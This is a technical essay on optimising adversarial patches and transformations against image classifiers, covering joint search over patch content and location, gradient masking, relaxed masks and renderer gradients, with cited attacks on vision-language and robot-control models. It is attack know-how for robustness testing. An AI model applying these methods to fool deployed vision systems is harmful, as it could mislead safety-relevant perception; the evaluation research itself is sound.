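# Optimising adversarial inputs when only some parameters have usable gradients

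## The problem: one loss, two kinds of parameter

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the usual case, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda", the attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier then gives the photograph another label. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that the altered images tend to fool other networks, including ones trained on different data.

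An attacker can set more than pixel colours. A printed patch also has a location in the scene, and in a simulated 3D scene the attacker can vary an object's texture, its pose and the camera's position. The model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, has usable derivatives with respect to the colours but none with respect to the patch's location. Derivatives with respect to pose or camera angle may be missing or may point the wrong way. Searching over both kinds of parameter at once is hard, and a tester whose search fails will overestimate the model's robustness.

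### Attacks, access and metrics

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the worst perturbation adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, so the same ε has a larger effect on larger images. This method also works on deep networks if the sign of the loss gradient replaces the sign of the weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

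Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t)) )

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed set, for instance all images within ε of the original at every pixel. Despite the name, an attack climbs: each step raises the loss.

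Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. An inner step looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this cut the error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error remains much higher on harder images and under stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' best model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small pixel changes as "largely unsolved".

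PGD needs gradients, so it requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defends this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the predictions, which may be bare labels or may include confidence scores. If they include scores (score-only access), the attacker can compute the loss at any input but not its derivative. This is enough for methods such as the random search in *Square Attack* (2019).

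Robust test accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack, and robust test error is the remaining share. Attack success rate is measured only on inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and is the share of those that it misclassifies under attack. The unit of computation is the function evaluation, which is one computation of the loss.

All these figures depend on the attack. Measuring the true robust accuracy would require finding the worst input in the allowed set, which is usually intractable, so a measured value is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Random testing is a poor substitute when failures are rare. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

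### From a patch to a joint objective

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be invisible and replaced a region of the image with a patch. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing the patch on the table changed the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence. The attack uses an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to a patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. Gradient steps tune p, while l and t are drawn at random.

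That operator already holds the two kinds of parameter. Write c for the content parameters, those with reliable gradients, such as the colours of a patch or a texture. Write ℓ for the placement parameters, whose gradients are missing or misleading: patch location, object pose, camera position. An image generator G turns both into an image, the model f classifies it, and the loss compares the answer with the true label y:

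L(c, ℓ) = loss( f(G(c, ℓ)), y )

The attack's joint objective is to maximise L(c, ℓ) over content c and placement ℓ. *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter) poses the problem in nearly these terms.

G can be a paste operation, which replaces the pixels inside a mask with the patch and keeps the rest of the image, as in the joint patch attack in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020). It can also be a renderer, a program that computes the image of a 3D scene. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) uses a renderer to insert a patch into a simulated truck trailer. It optimises the texture by gradient and avoids the placement problem by sampling positions from the visible surfaces.

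The two groups of parameters differ greatly in size. An 8 × 8 colour patch has 192 content values and two location coordinates. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses a 50 × 50 patch to attack models that control robots. That patch has 7,500 content values and still only two location coordinates.

According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), early attacks fixed the patch in a corner or on the centre of the object, and later ones began to optimise its position along with its texture. The attack on robot models draws a new random location at each step, much as Brown and colleagues did. This averages over locations, which is sensible for a patch that has to work wherever it ends up. The joint objective instead seeks the worst location for a given image, which a good average does little to identify.

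### Reliable, unavailable and misleading gradients

A gradient is reliable when following it leads to a loss near the highest attainable. There is good evidence that gradients for pixel values are reliable. Mądry and colleagues took individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, yet the final losses clustered tightly and had no outliers. An isolated, much higher maximum could still exist, but none of the runs found one. Even with a reliable gradient, an attack may need many steps. When Rao and colleagues attacked a patch-trained CIFAR-10 model with patches at random locations, robust test error was 16.4% after 10 content steps and 57.2% after 1,000.

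A gradient is unusable when the derivative does not exist or is zero. A patch's location, for example, has no derivative because it is set in whole-number pixel coordinates, which cannot change by an infinitesimal amount. Parameters that normally have usable gradients can also lose them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers of ballot images because the networks were so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the derivative to zero. Whether a gradient is usable therefore depends on the whole computation between the parameter and the loss.

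In the third case, software computes the gradient without error, but following it leads to a poor result. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured this most clearly in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. Interpolation between pixels makes this operation differentiable, so PGD applies. They compared 200 gradient steps from a random start with the worst of ten random transformations and with an exhaustive search over a grid of 775 transformations. The table gives a normally trained classifier's accuracy under each attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

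| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on every dataset. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many local maxima of low value and, on MNIST, wide flat regions, which explains why the gradient attack did worse. Starting from more points would probably have helped it, but the random attack already tries many points and needs no derivatives. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed the advantage of grid search and found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the grid result is probably close to the true worst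 case.

### The cost of using one method for everything

A tester who relies only on gradients can stop at a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its accuracy was 65.96% without an attack and 66.05% under the gradient attack, so it appeared immune by that test. Grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

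Ignoring placement has the same effect. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on adversarial patches in one fixed spot. Robust test error was 3.0% for patches in that spot, 85.6% for patches at random locations, and 93.9% when the attack also searched for a good location.

Robustness researchers call this problem gradient masking, where a model looks safe because its gradients are useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. It broke six of those completely and one partially. One warning sign it lists is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, so Carlini and colleagues advise running a gradient-free attack as a check. The ten random guesses in the table would meet this criterion. The cause there is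 the geometry of rotation and shift, and the classifiers contain no defence, so a tester cannot assume that an undefended model is free of the problem.

Dropping gradients altogether is also impractical, because the content has too many parameters. Grid search worked for Engstrom and colleagues with three parameters, but trying five values for each of the 192 numbers in an 8 × 8 patch would make about 10^134 combinations. A zeroth-order estimate, which approximates the gradient from loss values alone, needs far less computation, but the simplest version changes one parameter at a time and so needs 193 function evaluations for a single step on that patch. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

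Better sampling narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Venkatesh and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 patch and about 50 function evaluations. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that samples from a Gaussian and adapts it to the best samples, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52% when it optimised the patch's content and location together. PGD on the content, from random starts, reduced it to 28%.

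### Seven grey pixels

The obvious compromise is to use gradients for the content and another search method for the placement. The result depends heavily on how the two searches exchange information, as a small example shows.

For example, a linear score multiplies a row of seven grey pixels, each with value 0.5, by the weights 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, −8 and 4 and adds the results, which gives 2.5. The attacker wants to maximise this score, so it serves as the loss. The attacker may set one pixel, at position ℓ, to a value c between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This changes the score by w(c − 0.5), where w is the weight at that position.

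| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −8 | 4 |
| Gain with white (c = 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Gain with black (c = 0) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Gain with the better colour | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The content gradient is fully reliable here. It equals the weight, so white is best on a positive weight and black on a negative one. At pixel 2 with c = 1, the gain is 1.5. Moving the white pixel one place gives a gain of 0.5 on the left or 1 on the right, so a search that starts at pixel 2 and moves one place at a time stays there.

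The attacker now alternates between content and location steps, with an exact search at each step. The content step at pixel 2 keeps white. The location step tries white at all seven positions and picks pixel 7, for a gain of 2. The weight there is positive, so the next content step also keeps white. Neither step can improve on this, so the search stops with a gain of 2.

The joint optimum is pixel 6 with c = 0, which gives a gain of 4. Alternation missed it, even though both of its steps were exact, because the location step compared positions using only the current colour, white. With white, pixel 6 gives a gain of −4, the lowest in the row.

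The remedy is to judge a placement by the best content for that placement. The best-content loss is

φ(ℓ) = max over c of L(c, ℓ)

and the highest value of φ is by definition the joint maximum. The last row of the table is φ for this example (as a gain over the starting score), and it peaks at pixel 6.

Alternation can work from some starting points. If the attacker starts with a black pixel and searches for the location first, the first move goes straight to pixel 6. Starting at pixel 6 also works, because the content step turns the pixel black and the search stays there. Random restarts help because they may hit one of these starts. Although φ judges locations correctly, a search using one-pixel moves on the last row still gets stuck at pixel 2, where the neighbours score 0.5 and 1.

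Choosing the location with a test that uses less compute can also miss the optimum. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that process infrared images, slides a plain grey patch around the image, fixes the location where it does the most harm, and then optimises the content. In the seven-pixel row, a grey patch of value 0.5 would have no effect at any location, because the pixels already have that value. On a real image the grey patch is informative, but it measures how much the model relies on what the patch covers, which may differ from how much harm the best patch could do there.

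In the example, φ is easy to compute because the best colour follows from the sign of one weight. With a deep network, each value of φ requires its own PGD run, which gives only a lower bound. An 8 × 8 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image at 625 positions, so a hundred content steps at each would take 62,500 function evaluations per image, far too many for adversarial training.

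## Why patch location has no useful gradient, and what relaxing it recovers

Trying every patch position takes too much computation for adversarial training, and a derivative that pointed towards better positions would avoid much of it. The standard way of pasting a patch has no such derivative, so several attacks use a smoother operation during the search and return to whole pixels at the end. Some of these operations compare a position only with its immediate neighbours, while others give information about the whole image.

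### The paste operator and its hard mask

A patch attack builds its image with the formula

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x is the original image, δ holds the patch's colours in an array as large as the image, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The mask m is 1 on the pixels that the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. In *IAP* (2025), an attack with nearly invisible patches, the ones form a rectangle whose corner sits at a whole-number pixel (i, j). Those two coordinates are the placement parameters, and they affect the image only through m.

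The colours cause no trouble. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂δ = m ⊙ ∂L/∂x'

Backpropagation gives ∂L/∂x', the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel of the patched image, and the mask sets the entries outside the patch to zero.

The loss has no derivative with respect to the patch coordinates i and j because it is defined only at whole pixels. Rounding to the nearest pixel defines it at fractional coordinates too, and *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) lists this rule among the ways to sample an image. The loss is then a staircase whose derivative is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so gradient ascent never moves the patch.

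### Sliding a patch between pixels

The usual repair is bilinear interpolation, which Jaderberg and colleagues built into a network module that shifts and warps images. A patch pixel at position 2.3 in a row goes 70% onto pixel 2 and 30% onto pixel 3. In two dimensions, the value at a fractional point (x, y) is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

V(x, y) = Σ U(j, k) · max(0, 1 − |x − j|) · max(0, 1 − |y − k|)

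Here U(j, k) is the source image's value at column j and row k. An affine warp combines this rule with a matrix that shifts, rotates, scales or skews the coordinates. The derivative of V with respect to x now exists almost everywhere. It equals the pixel values just right of x minus those just left of it, weighted by how close they are to row y.

The row of seven grey pixels from the previous section shows how little this tells the attacker. A white pixel gains 1.5 at position 2 and 1 at position 3. At a fraction t of the way from 2 to 3, the gain is

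(1 − t) · 1.5 + t · 1 = 1.5 − 0.5t

The slope is −0.5, which moves the search back to pixel 2. Between pixels 1 and 2 the slope is +1, which also leads to pixel 2, so pixel 2 remains a local maximum, as does pixel 5. With small steps, a white pixel reaches its best position, pixel 7, only if it starts between pixels 6 and 7, which is a sixth of the row.

Interpolation gives the location a derivative, but that derivative depends only on adjacent pixels. Changing the weight of pixel 7 from 4 to 400 would not change the slope near pixel 2.

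Interpolation can even add obstacles. Suppose the attacker re-optimises the colour at each position, including fractional ones. Between pixel 5 (weight 2) and pixel 6 (weight −8), the combined weight is 2 − 10t, and the best gain is half its absolute value. The gain is 1 at pixel 5, falls to 0 at t = 0.2, then rises to 4 at pixel 6. A search in whole-pixel moves would go directly from 1 to 4, but a gradient search starting at pixel 5 stays there because the gain dips between the pixels. The dip exists only because interpolation spreads one colour over both pixels. Blending causes a similar problem for larger patches by blurring them. For example, shifting a black-and-white checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by half a pixel turns its inside into uniform grey.

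Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, cropped the centre of a photograph, moved the crop elsewhere and checked whether the gradient pointed back to the centre. With bilinear sampling, it did so reliably only when the crop was close to the centre. In 80 alignment trials with random rotations, scalings and shifts, bilinear sampling did worse than their own method even at full resolution, and it broke down when the images were shrunk eightfold.

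Their method samples eight extra points at random around each pixel, fits a linear function to the values and uses its slope as the gradient. Spreading the points more widely let the search succeed from a starting position further from the correct one, but blurred the image and made the final alignment less exact. The backward pass also ran at 40% of the speed of bilinear sampling. An attack would probably benefit less than alignment, which has one correct answer, because an attack's loss may have many unrelated peaks.

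*SmoothShift* (2026) reports that shifting an attacked image by a few pixels weakened attacks on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. This protection dropped sharply at shifts of 14 and 28 pixels, which are one and two widths of the squares into which the model's image encoder divides its input. The slope measured at a shift of one or two pixels does not show that the attacks recover at 14.

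### Gradient steps against random guesses

Engstrom and colleagues used this same interpolation when they found that ten random rotations and shifts beat 200 gradient steps. Their attack sends the pixel at (u, v) to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv)

where θ is the angle and (δu, δv) is the shift. Each gradient step was 1% of the parameter's range. Two hundred full steps could cross the range twice, so a shortage of steps is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

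The earlier table covered ordinary classifiers. The next one gives accuracy for classifiers trained on adversarial pixel changes and for classifiers trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Classifier | No attack | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 random | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial pixels | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial pixels | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
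| MNIST, random transformations | 99.53% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |

The gradient attack can also rank models wrongly. On MNIST, pixel training seems to help slightly under gradient steps, but under grid search the pixel-trained model has only 1.20% accuracy, against 26.02% for the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained model has 33.24% accuracy under gradient steps, against 62.69% for the ordinary classifier, but does slightly better than it under grid search. A tester therefore cannot correct the gradient result by subtracting a fixed margin.

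The paper's plots help explain the failure. Besides the uneven loss surfaces described earlier, they show which rotation angles fool the classifier for each of 50 randomly chosen images. These angles fall into separate ranges, with correctly classified angles in between. A gradient search that starts between ranges can stop at a low local maximum of the loss without reaching any of them.

Random guessing works better because the ranges of successful transformations are often wide. For a significant fraction of the images, at least a fifth of the grid's transformations succeed. If exactly a fifth succeed for an image, ten independent draws all miss with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%.

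The attack works even when it pushes no part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border that kept the whole image visible and trained classifiers on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

They also used random guessing in training, drawing ten transformations of each image and training on the one with the highest loss. Compared with training on a single random transformation, this raised accuracy under grid search from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet. This method took about six times as long as standard training.

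These experiments moved the whole image, by at most three pixels in each direction on CIFAR-10. A patch can move much further while the rest of the image stays still, so the results are only indirect evidence about patch location.

### A generator that outputs a location

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), applied interpolation to the patch itself. GDPA trains a neural network to produce a patch and its location for any image. An encoder extracts features from the image. One output branch turns them into the patch's colours, and another turns them into two raw numbers for the location. GDPA divides those numbers by a constant β and passes them through tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1.

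An affine warp then moves a centred patch and a centred mask to that location, and the paste formula combines them with the image. Since every operation is differentiable, the classifier's loss can train both branches together. The location branch learns from many training images, so it does not have to climb each image's loss surface from a single starting point.

The table compares attack success rates for learned and random locations on face photographs and on ImageNet.

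| Share of pixels in the patch | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, random location | 35.4% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| Faces, learned location | 46.3% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, random location | 91.6% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, learned location | 96.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Learned locations clearly help with small patches on faces, but most of the gain seems to come from finding a spot that suits faces in general. Li and Ji also tried the 2% patch at 25 fixed locations, using the same spot for every face. The best one, near the eyes, reached 73.9%. Choosing a location for each image added only 2.5 points, out of a total gain of 17.6 points over random placement.

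The location branch was also sensitive to β. With 5% patches on faces, success was 88.4% at β = 3000, but 20.8% at β = 500 and 15.6% at β = 100. When β is small, the raw numbers land on the flat ends of tanh, where the derivative is almost zero, and the patch stays in a corner. When β is very large, the patch hardly leaves the centre. At β = 7000, most patches sat near the middle of the face and success was still 87.9%, which again suggests that the exact location mattered little at this patch size.

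GDPA's final patch can sit between pixels, and rounding its location to whole pixels moves it by up to half a pixel along each axis. That shift is trivial for the 23-pixel-wide patch that covers 1% of a face photograph. But on the 32 × 32 traffic signs that Li and Ji also attacked, the smallest patch was three pixels wide, so the shift can be as much as a sixth of its width.

Rounding the patch's location to whole pixels also changes its edges. GDPA interpolates both the mask and the patch and then multiplies them, so an edge pixel with a mask weight of 0.5 gets half the original image's colour but only a quarter of the patch's. This creates a dark rim at fractional locations, which rounding removes.

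The GDPA generator's clearest advantage is its speed after training. It attacked 470 face images in 2.76 seconds, while PGD took 108.31 seconds and an exhaustive location search followed by content optimisation took 248.82 seconds. This speed makes it practical for adversarial training. A face classifier trained against GDPA kept 88.2% accuracy under GDPA's own attack, while one trained against the exhaustive method kept 86.9%. Under an attack confined to the shape of an eyeglass frame, they kept 94.9% and 85.9% respectively.

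### A soft outline

A patch's shape is as discrete as its location, because each pixel lies either inside or outside the outline. In *Shape Matters*, Chen, Li and colleagues made the outline differentiable by describing it with rays drawn from a centre point in evenly spaced directions. The ray lengths are the shape parameters. Each pair of neighbouring rays forms a triangle with the line joining their ends, and these triangles make up the patch.

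To find the mask value of a pixel C, the method draws a line from O through C and finds the point D where it crosses the outline. The ratio |CO| / |DO| is below 1 inside the patch and above 1 outside. A steep S-curve turns this ratio q into a number between 0 and 1:

Φ(q) = (tanh(−100(q − 1)) + 1) / 2

Each iteration takes a gradient step on the colours and another on the ray lengths, with a penalty if the patch exceeds its area limit. After 70 of the 100 iterations, the method rounds the mask to zeros and ones. The remaining 30 iterations adjust only the colours, to fit the sharpened outline.

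Because the curve is steep, rounding changes little. The mask falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as q goes from 0.99 to 1.01, which on a ray of 20 pixels is a band less than half a pixel wide. The steepness also makes the gradient local, because only pixels very close to the outline have a noticeable derivative. The shape can move gradually outwards or inwards, but its gradient carries no information about distant parts of the image. Chen and colleagues chose the patch's position at random and then held it fixed.

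Shape still made a measurable difference. Attacks on an ImageNet classifier with plain white patches, covering at most about 3% of the image, isolated its effect. A circle fooled the classifier on 3.3% of images, a square on 1.3% and the optimised shape on 23.6%. When the colours were optimised too, the advantage of optimising shape shrank as the patch grew. At a nominal area of 1%, the success rate was 78.8% for the deformable patch and 74.4% for a circle, but at 3% the rates were 97.9% and 97.8%.

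*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) replaces the rays with a smooth closed curve built from sine and cosine waves. It computes each pixel's winding number, which counts how many times the curve goes around that pixel, and clips the absolute value to between 0 and 1. The exact winding number is constant on either side of the curve, so its derivative there is zero. The usable gradient comes from approximating the winding number with a sum over a finite number of points on the curve. The approximation blurs the count near the outline, so this gradient too is mostly local.

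### One mask value for every pixel

Another relaxation gives each pixel its own mask value instead of sliding or stretching a patch. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it for patches made of several separate pieces. The attack minimises an adversarial loss plus penalty terms over a binary mask M and continuous colours Δ. This is a mixed-integer problem, meaning some variables must be whole numbers. The method switches pixels on or off only in 7 × 7 blocks to keep the pieces from becoming too small.

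Even so, enumeration is hopeless. A 224 × 224 image has 1,024 such blocks, and there are more than 10^57 ways to choose the 30 blocks that make up a 3% patch. He and colleagues solve the problem in two stages:

1. They let each mask value vary between 0 and 1, so that the patch becomes partly transparent, and optimise mask and colours together by gradient descent. A penalty called group lasso pushes the mask values of whole blocks towards zero. The method then ranks the blocks by their total mask value and keeps the highest until it has used up the allowed area.
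2. They set the chosen blocks to 1 and all others to 0, and continue optimising the colours alone.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel's mask value is the derivative with respect to the pixel's colour times the patch's colour minus the original colour, summed over the colour channels. This relaxation gives a derivative at every pixel, however far it is from the current patch, whereas interpolation only gives one for small shifts of the patch.

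Relaxing the location in the seven-pixel row gives each pixel its own mask value and colour. Once the colours reach their best values, the slope of the score with respect to each mask value equals that pixel's best-content gain, which is 4 for pixel 6, 2 for pixel 7 and at most 1.5 elsewhere. A penalty of 3 per unit of mask then leaves only pixel 6, the joint optimum, with a positive slope.

The result is this clean because the score is linear, so no pixel's contribution depends on another's. The result also requires the mask at pixel 6 to stay above zero until the pixel's colour has turned dark, because the colour's derivative is proportional to the mask value. If a pixel's mask reaches zero too early, its colour stops changing.

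Rounding does more damage here than with a sliding patch. A white patch pixel with mask value 0.3 on a black background appears dark grey, but it turns white once the mask becomes 1. A faint pattern spread over many blocks may fool the classifier only as a whole, and the selection step discards most of it. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) makes the same objection to relaxed methods that change only a few pixels, arguing that their result probably no longer fools the model after rounding. The second stage of He and colleagues' method can repair the colours, but it cannot replace a badly chosen block.

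An older alternative keeps the whole-number constraint in the problem. The attack SAPF (2020), as summarised in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021), jointly chooses which pixels to change and by how much, with an explicit limit on the number of pixels. The binary masks are exactly the points where a cube meets the sphere through its corners, so SAPF can express the whole-number constraint as two continuous constraints.

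He and colleagues tried this solver on their own problem, with patches covering 12% of ImageNet images. It left an undefended classifier with 1.2% accuracy, against 0.8% for the two-stage method. Both figures are too close to zero to show much difference between the solvers. He and colleagues suggest that the older solver's extra variables and settings make it harder to tune.

Optimising the mask also brought little advantage against undefended classifiers. With 3% patches on ImageNet, accuracy was 6.2% for a square patch at a random fixed location, 4.7% for Rao and colleagues' location-optimised patch and 4.4% for He and colleagues' method. He and colleagues' attack also had to keep its changes inconspicuous and work when parts of the image were covered, so its result understates what a free choice of mask could achieve. Still, the results show that a large patch leaves little room for improvement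 on a weak model.

### Binary masks throughout the search

Rounding only at the end creates the mismatch between the relaxed answer and the final patch, which an attack can avoid by rounding at every step. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which changes a limited number of separate pixels, stores a continuous score for each pixel but builds the attacked image from a binary mask. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) rounds a soft circular mask before pasting the patch.

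*Location Matters* (2026) adapts Sparse-PGD to protect face photographs from imitation by image generators. It computes the loss with a hard mask that is 1 at the k highest-scoring pixels, but uses the derivative of a soft mask in the backward pass. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator.

The loss is then always computed on an image the attack could produce, so no final rounding of the mask can weaken the result. However, the derivative belongs to a different function from the one the attack evaluates. Scores can change for many steps without altering which pixels are in the top k, leaving the mask unchanged. *Location Matters* therefore randomly reinitialises both the scores and the perturbation if the mask has not changed for a set number of steps.

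*PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on the vision-language models used in automated driving, also computes the gradient with respect to the mask. It adds the positive part of that gradient to a running total for each pixel and keeps the pixels whose total exceeds a threshold, which rises until the mask is small enough. Because the method uses the gradient to rank regions, it never has to move a patch by gradient steps on its position.

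Other recent attacks don't use a location gradient. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* pastes its patch through an affine warp, but uses the gradients through the warp only to update the patch's colours. *InfraQR* avoids jointly optimising a continuous location because this would add complexity and make different patch designs harder to compare fairly. To keep comparisons fair, it also gives competing attacks the position that its own grey-patch search found.

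## Why moving objects and cameras breaks a renderer's gradients

The previous section covered moving a flat patch across a finished image. In a 3D scene, the attacker moves an object, a light or the camera, and a renderer computes the new image. The renderer's derivative with respect to a texture colour is reliable, but its derivative with respect to an object's position is often zero or has the wrong sign, because the usual calculation leaves out changes at the edges of objects. Computer graphics researchers have several ways to restore the missing part, but the corrected gradient may still lead to a weak attack.

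### A pixel as an average of light

A pixel collects light over a small area. Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, writes its colour as

I = ∬ k(x, y) L(x, y) dx dy

where L(x, y) is the light that reaches the point (x, y) on the image plane and k is a filter that weights the points in the pixel. L is often an integral too, because the light leaving a surface depends on the light arriving there from every direction.

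These integrals rarely have an exact formula, so a ray tracer estimates them by Monte Carlo sampling. It picks random points in the pixel, follows a ray from each into the scene and averages the results. A rasteriser, the faster kind of renderer common in games, projects the scene's triangles onto the screen and usually colours each pixel from the nearest triangle that covers it.

Both kinds of renderer must determine which surface is in front at a given point. That surface changes abruptly at an object's outline, which is called a visibility discontinuity. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a white triangle beside two black ones. A pixel inside the white triangle takes its colour from the triangle's three white corners. Moving a corner slightly leaves the pixel white, so the derivative is zero, even though moving the corner far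 enough would turn the pixel black.

### One edge in one pixel

Suppose a one-dimensional pixel spans 0 to 1 and is white (1) to the left of an edge at p and black (0) to the right. Its true value is its average brightness, p, so the derivative with respect to p is 1.

A renderer with samples at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 checks whether x < p at each sample and averages the four results. As the edge p moves right, the average jumps from 0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, once for each sample the edge passes. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, applies the chain rule to every operation in the program. Because a tiny change in p does not change the outcome of x < p, automatic differentiation returns a derivative of 0. A thousand samples would make the jumps smaller, but the derivative between them would still be 0.

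Bangaru, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities*, use the same integral and trace the error to the software replacing the integral with a sum before differentiating. An optimiser that relies on the resulting derivative never moves the edge from its starting position.

A finite difference, which subtracts the pixel's value at p − h from its value at p + h and divides by 2h, is also unreliable. With p = 0.5 and h = 0.01, no sample lies between the two positions, so the result is 0. With p = 0.37 and the same h, the sample at 0.375 lies between them, so the result is 0.25 / 0.02 = 12.5. A wider step of h = 0.25 at p = 0.5 gives the correct derivative of 1. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (Fries, 2018) describes the same high error in finite differences of sampled discontinuous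 functions.

Automatic differentiation can also return the wrong sign. Suppose the white area is an object that is brightest at its edge, with brightness 1 − (p − x)/2 at point x. As the object moves right, each fixed point inside it darkens by 0.5 per unit of movement. At p = 0.5, two of the four samples lie inside the object, so automatic differentiation returns −0.25. The true pixel value is p − p²/4, whose derivative at 0.5 is +0.75. An attacker using the computed gradient to brighten this pixel would move the object left, which darkens the pixel.

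The omitted part of the gradient can be large in real scenes. According to *Spline-Based Boundary Representations for Sparse View Reconstruction and Simulation Using Isogeometric Analysis* (2026), gradients from shading are typically small, while those from outlines are large when the rendered outline does not match the target.

### The boundary term

The derivative of an integral with a moving edge has two parts. For a scene parameter θ,

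dI/dθ = ∫_P (∂f/∂θ) dA + ∫_B Δf · V dℓ

The symbols are:

- f is the brightness at a point, including the filter weight.
- P is the area of the pixel, and dA is a small piece of it.
- B is the set of edges inside the pixel, and dℓ is a short length of edge.
- Δf is the jump in f across the edge: the value just behind the edge minus the value just ahead of it, where "ahead" is the direction of a chosen line perpendicular to the edge.
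- V is the speed at which the edge moves ahead as θ increases.

The first integral is the interior term and the second is the boundary term. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (Zeng, Cai and Zhao, 2025) gives the same split for light arriving at a surface. The split follows from the Reynolds transport theorem, a standard tool of fluid mechanics.

In the black-and-white pixel, θ is p. The brightness is constant on both sides, so the interior term is 0. The only edge is the point x = p, where the jump is 1 − 0 = 1 and the speed is 1, so the boundary term adds the missing 1. For the object that is brightest at its edge, the interior term is −0.25 and the boundary term is 1, so they sum to the correct gradient, 0.75.

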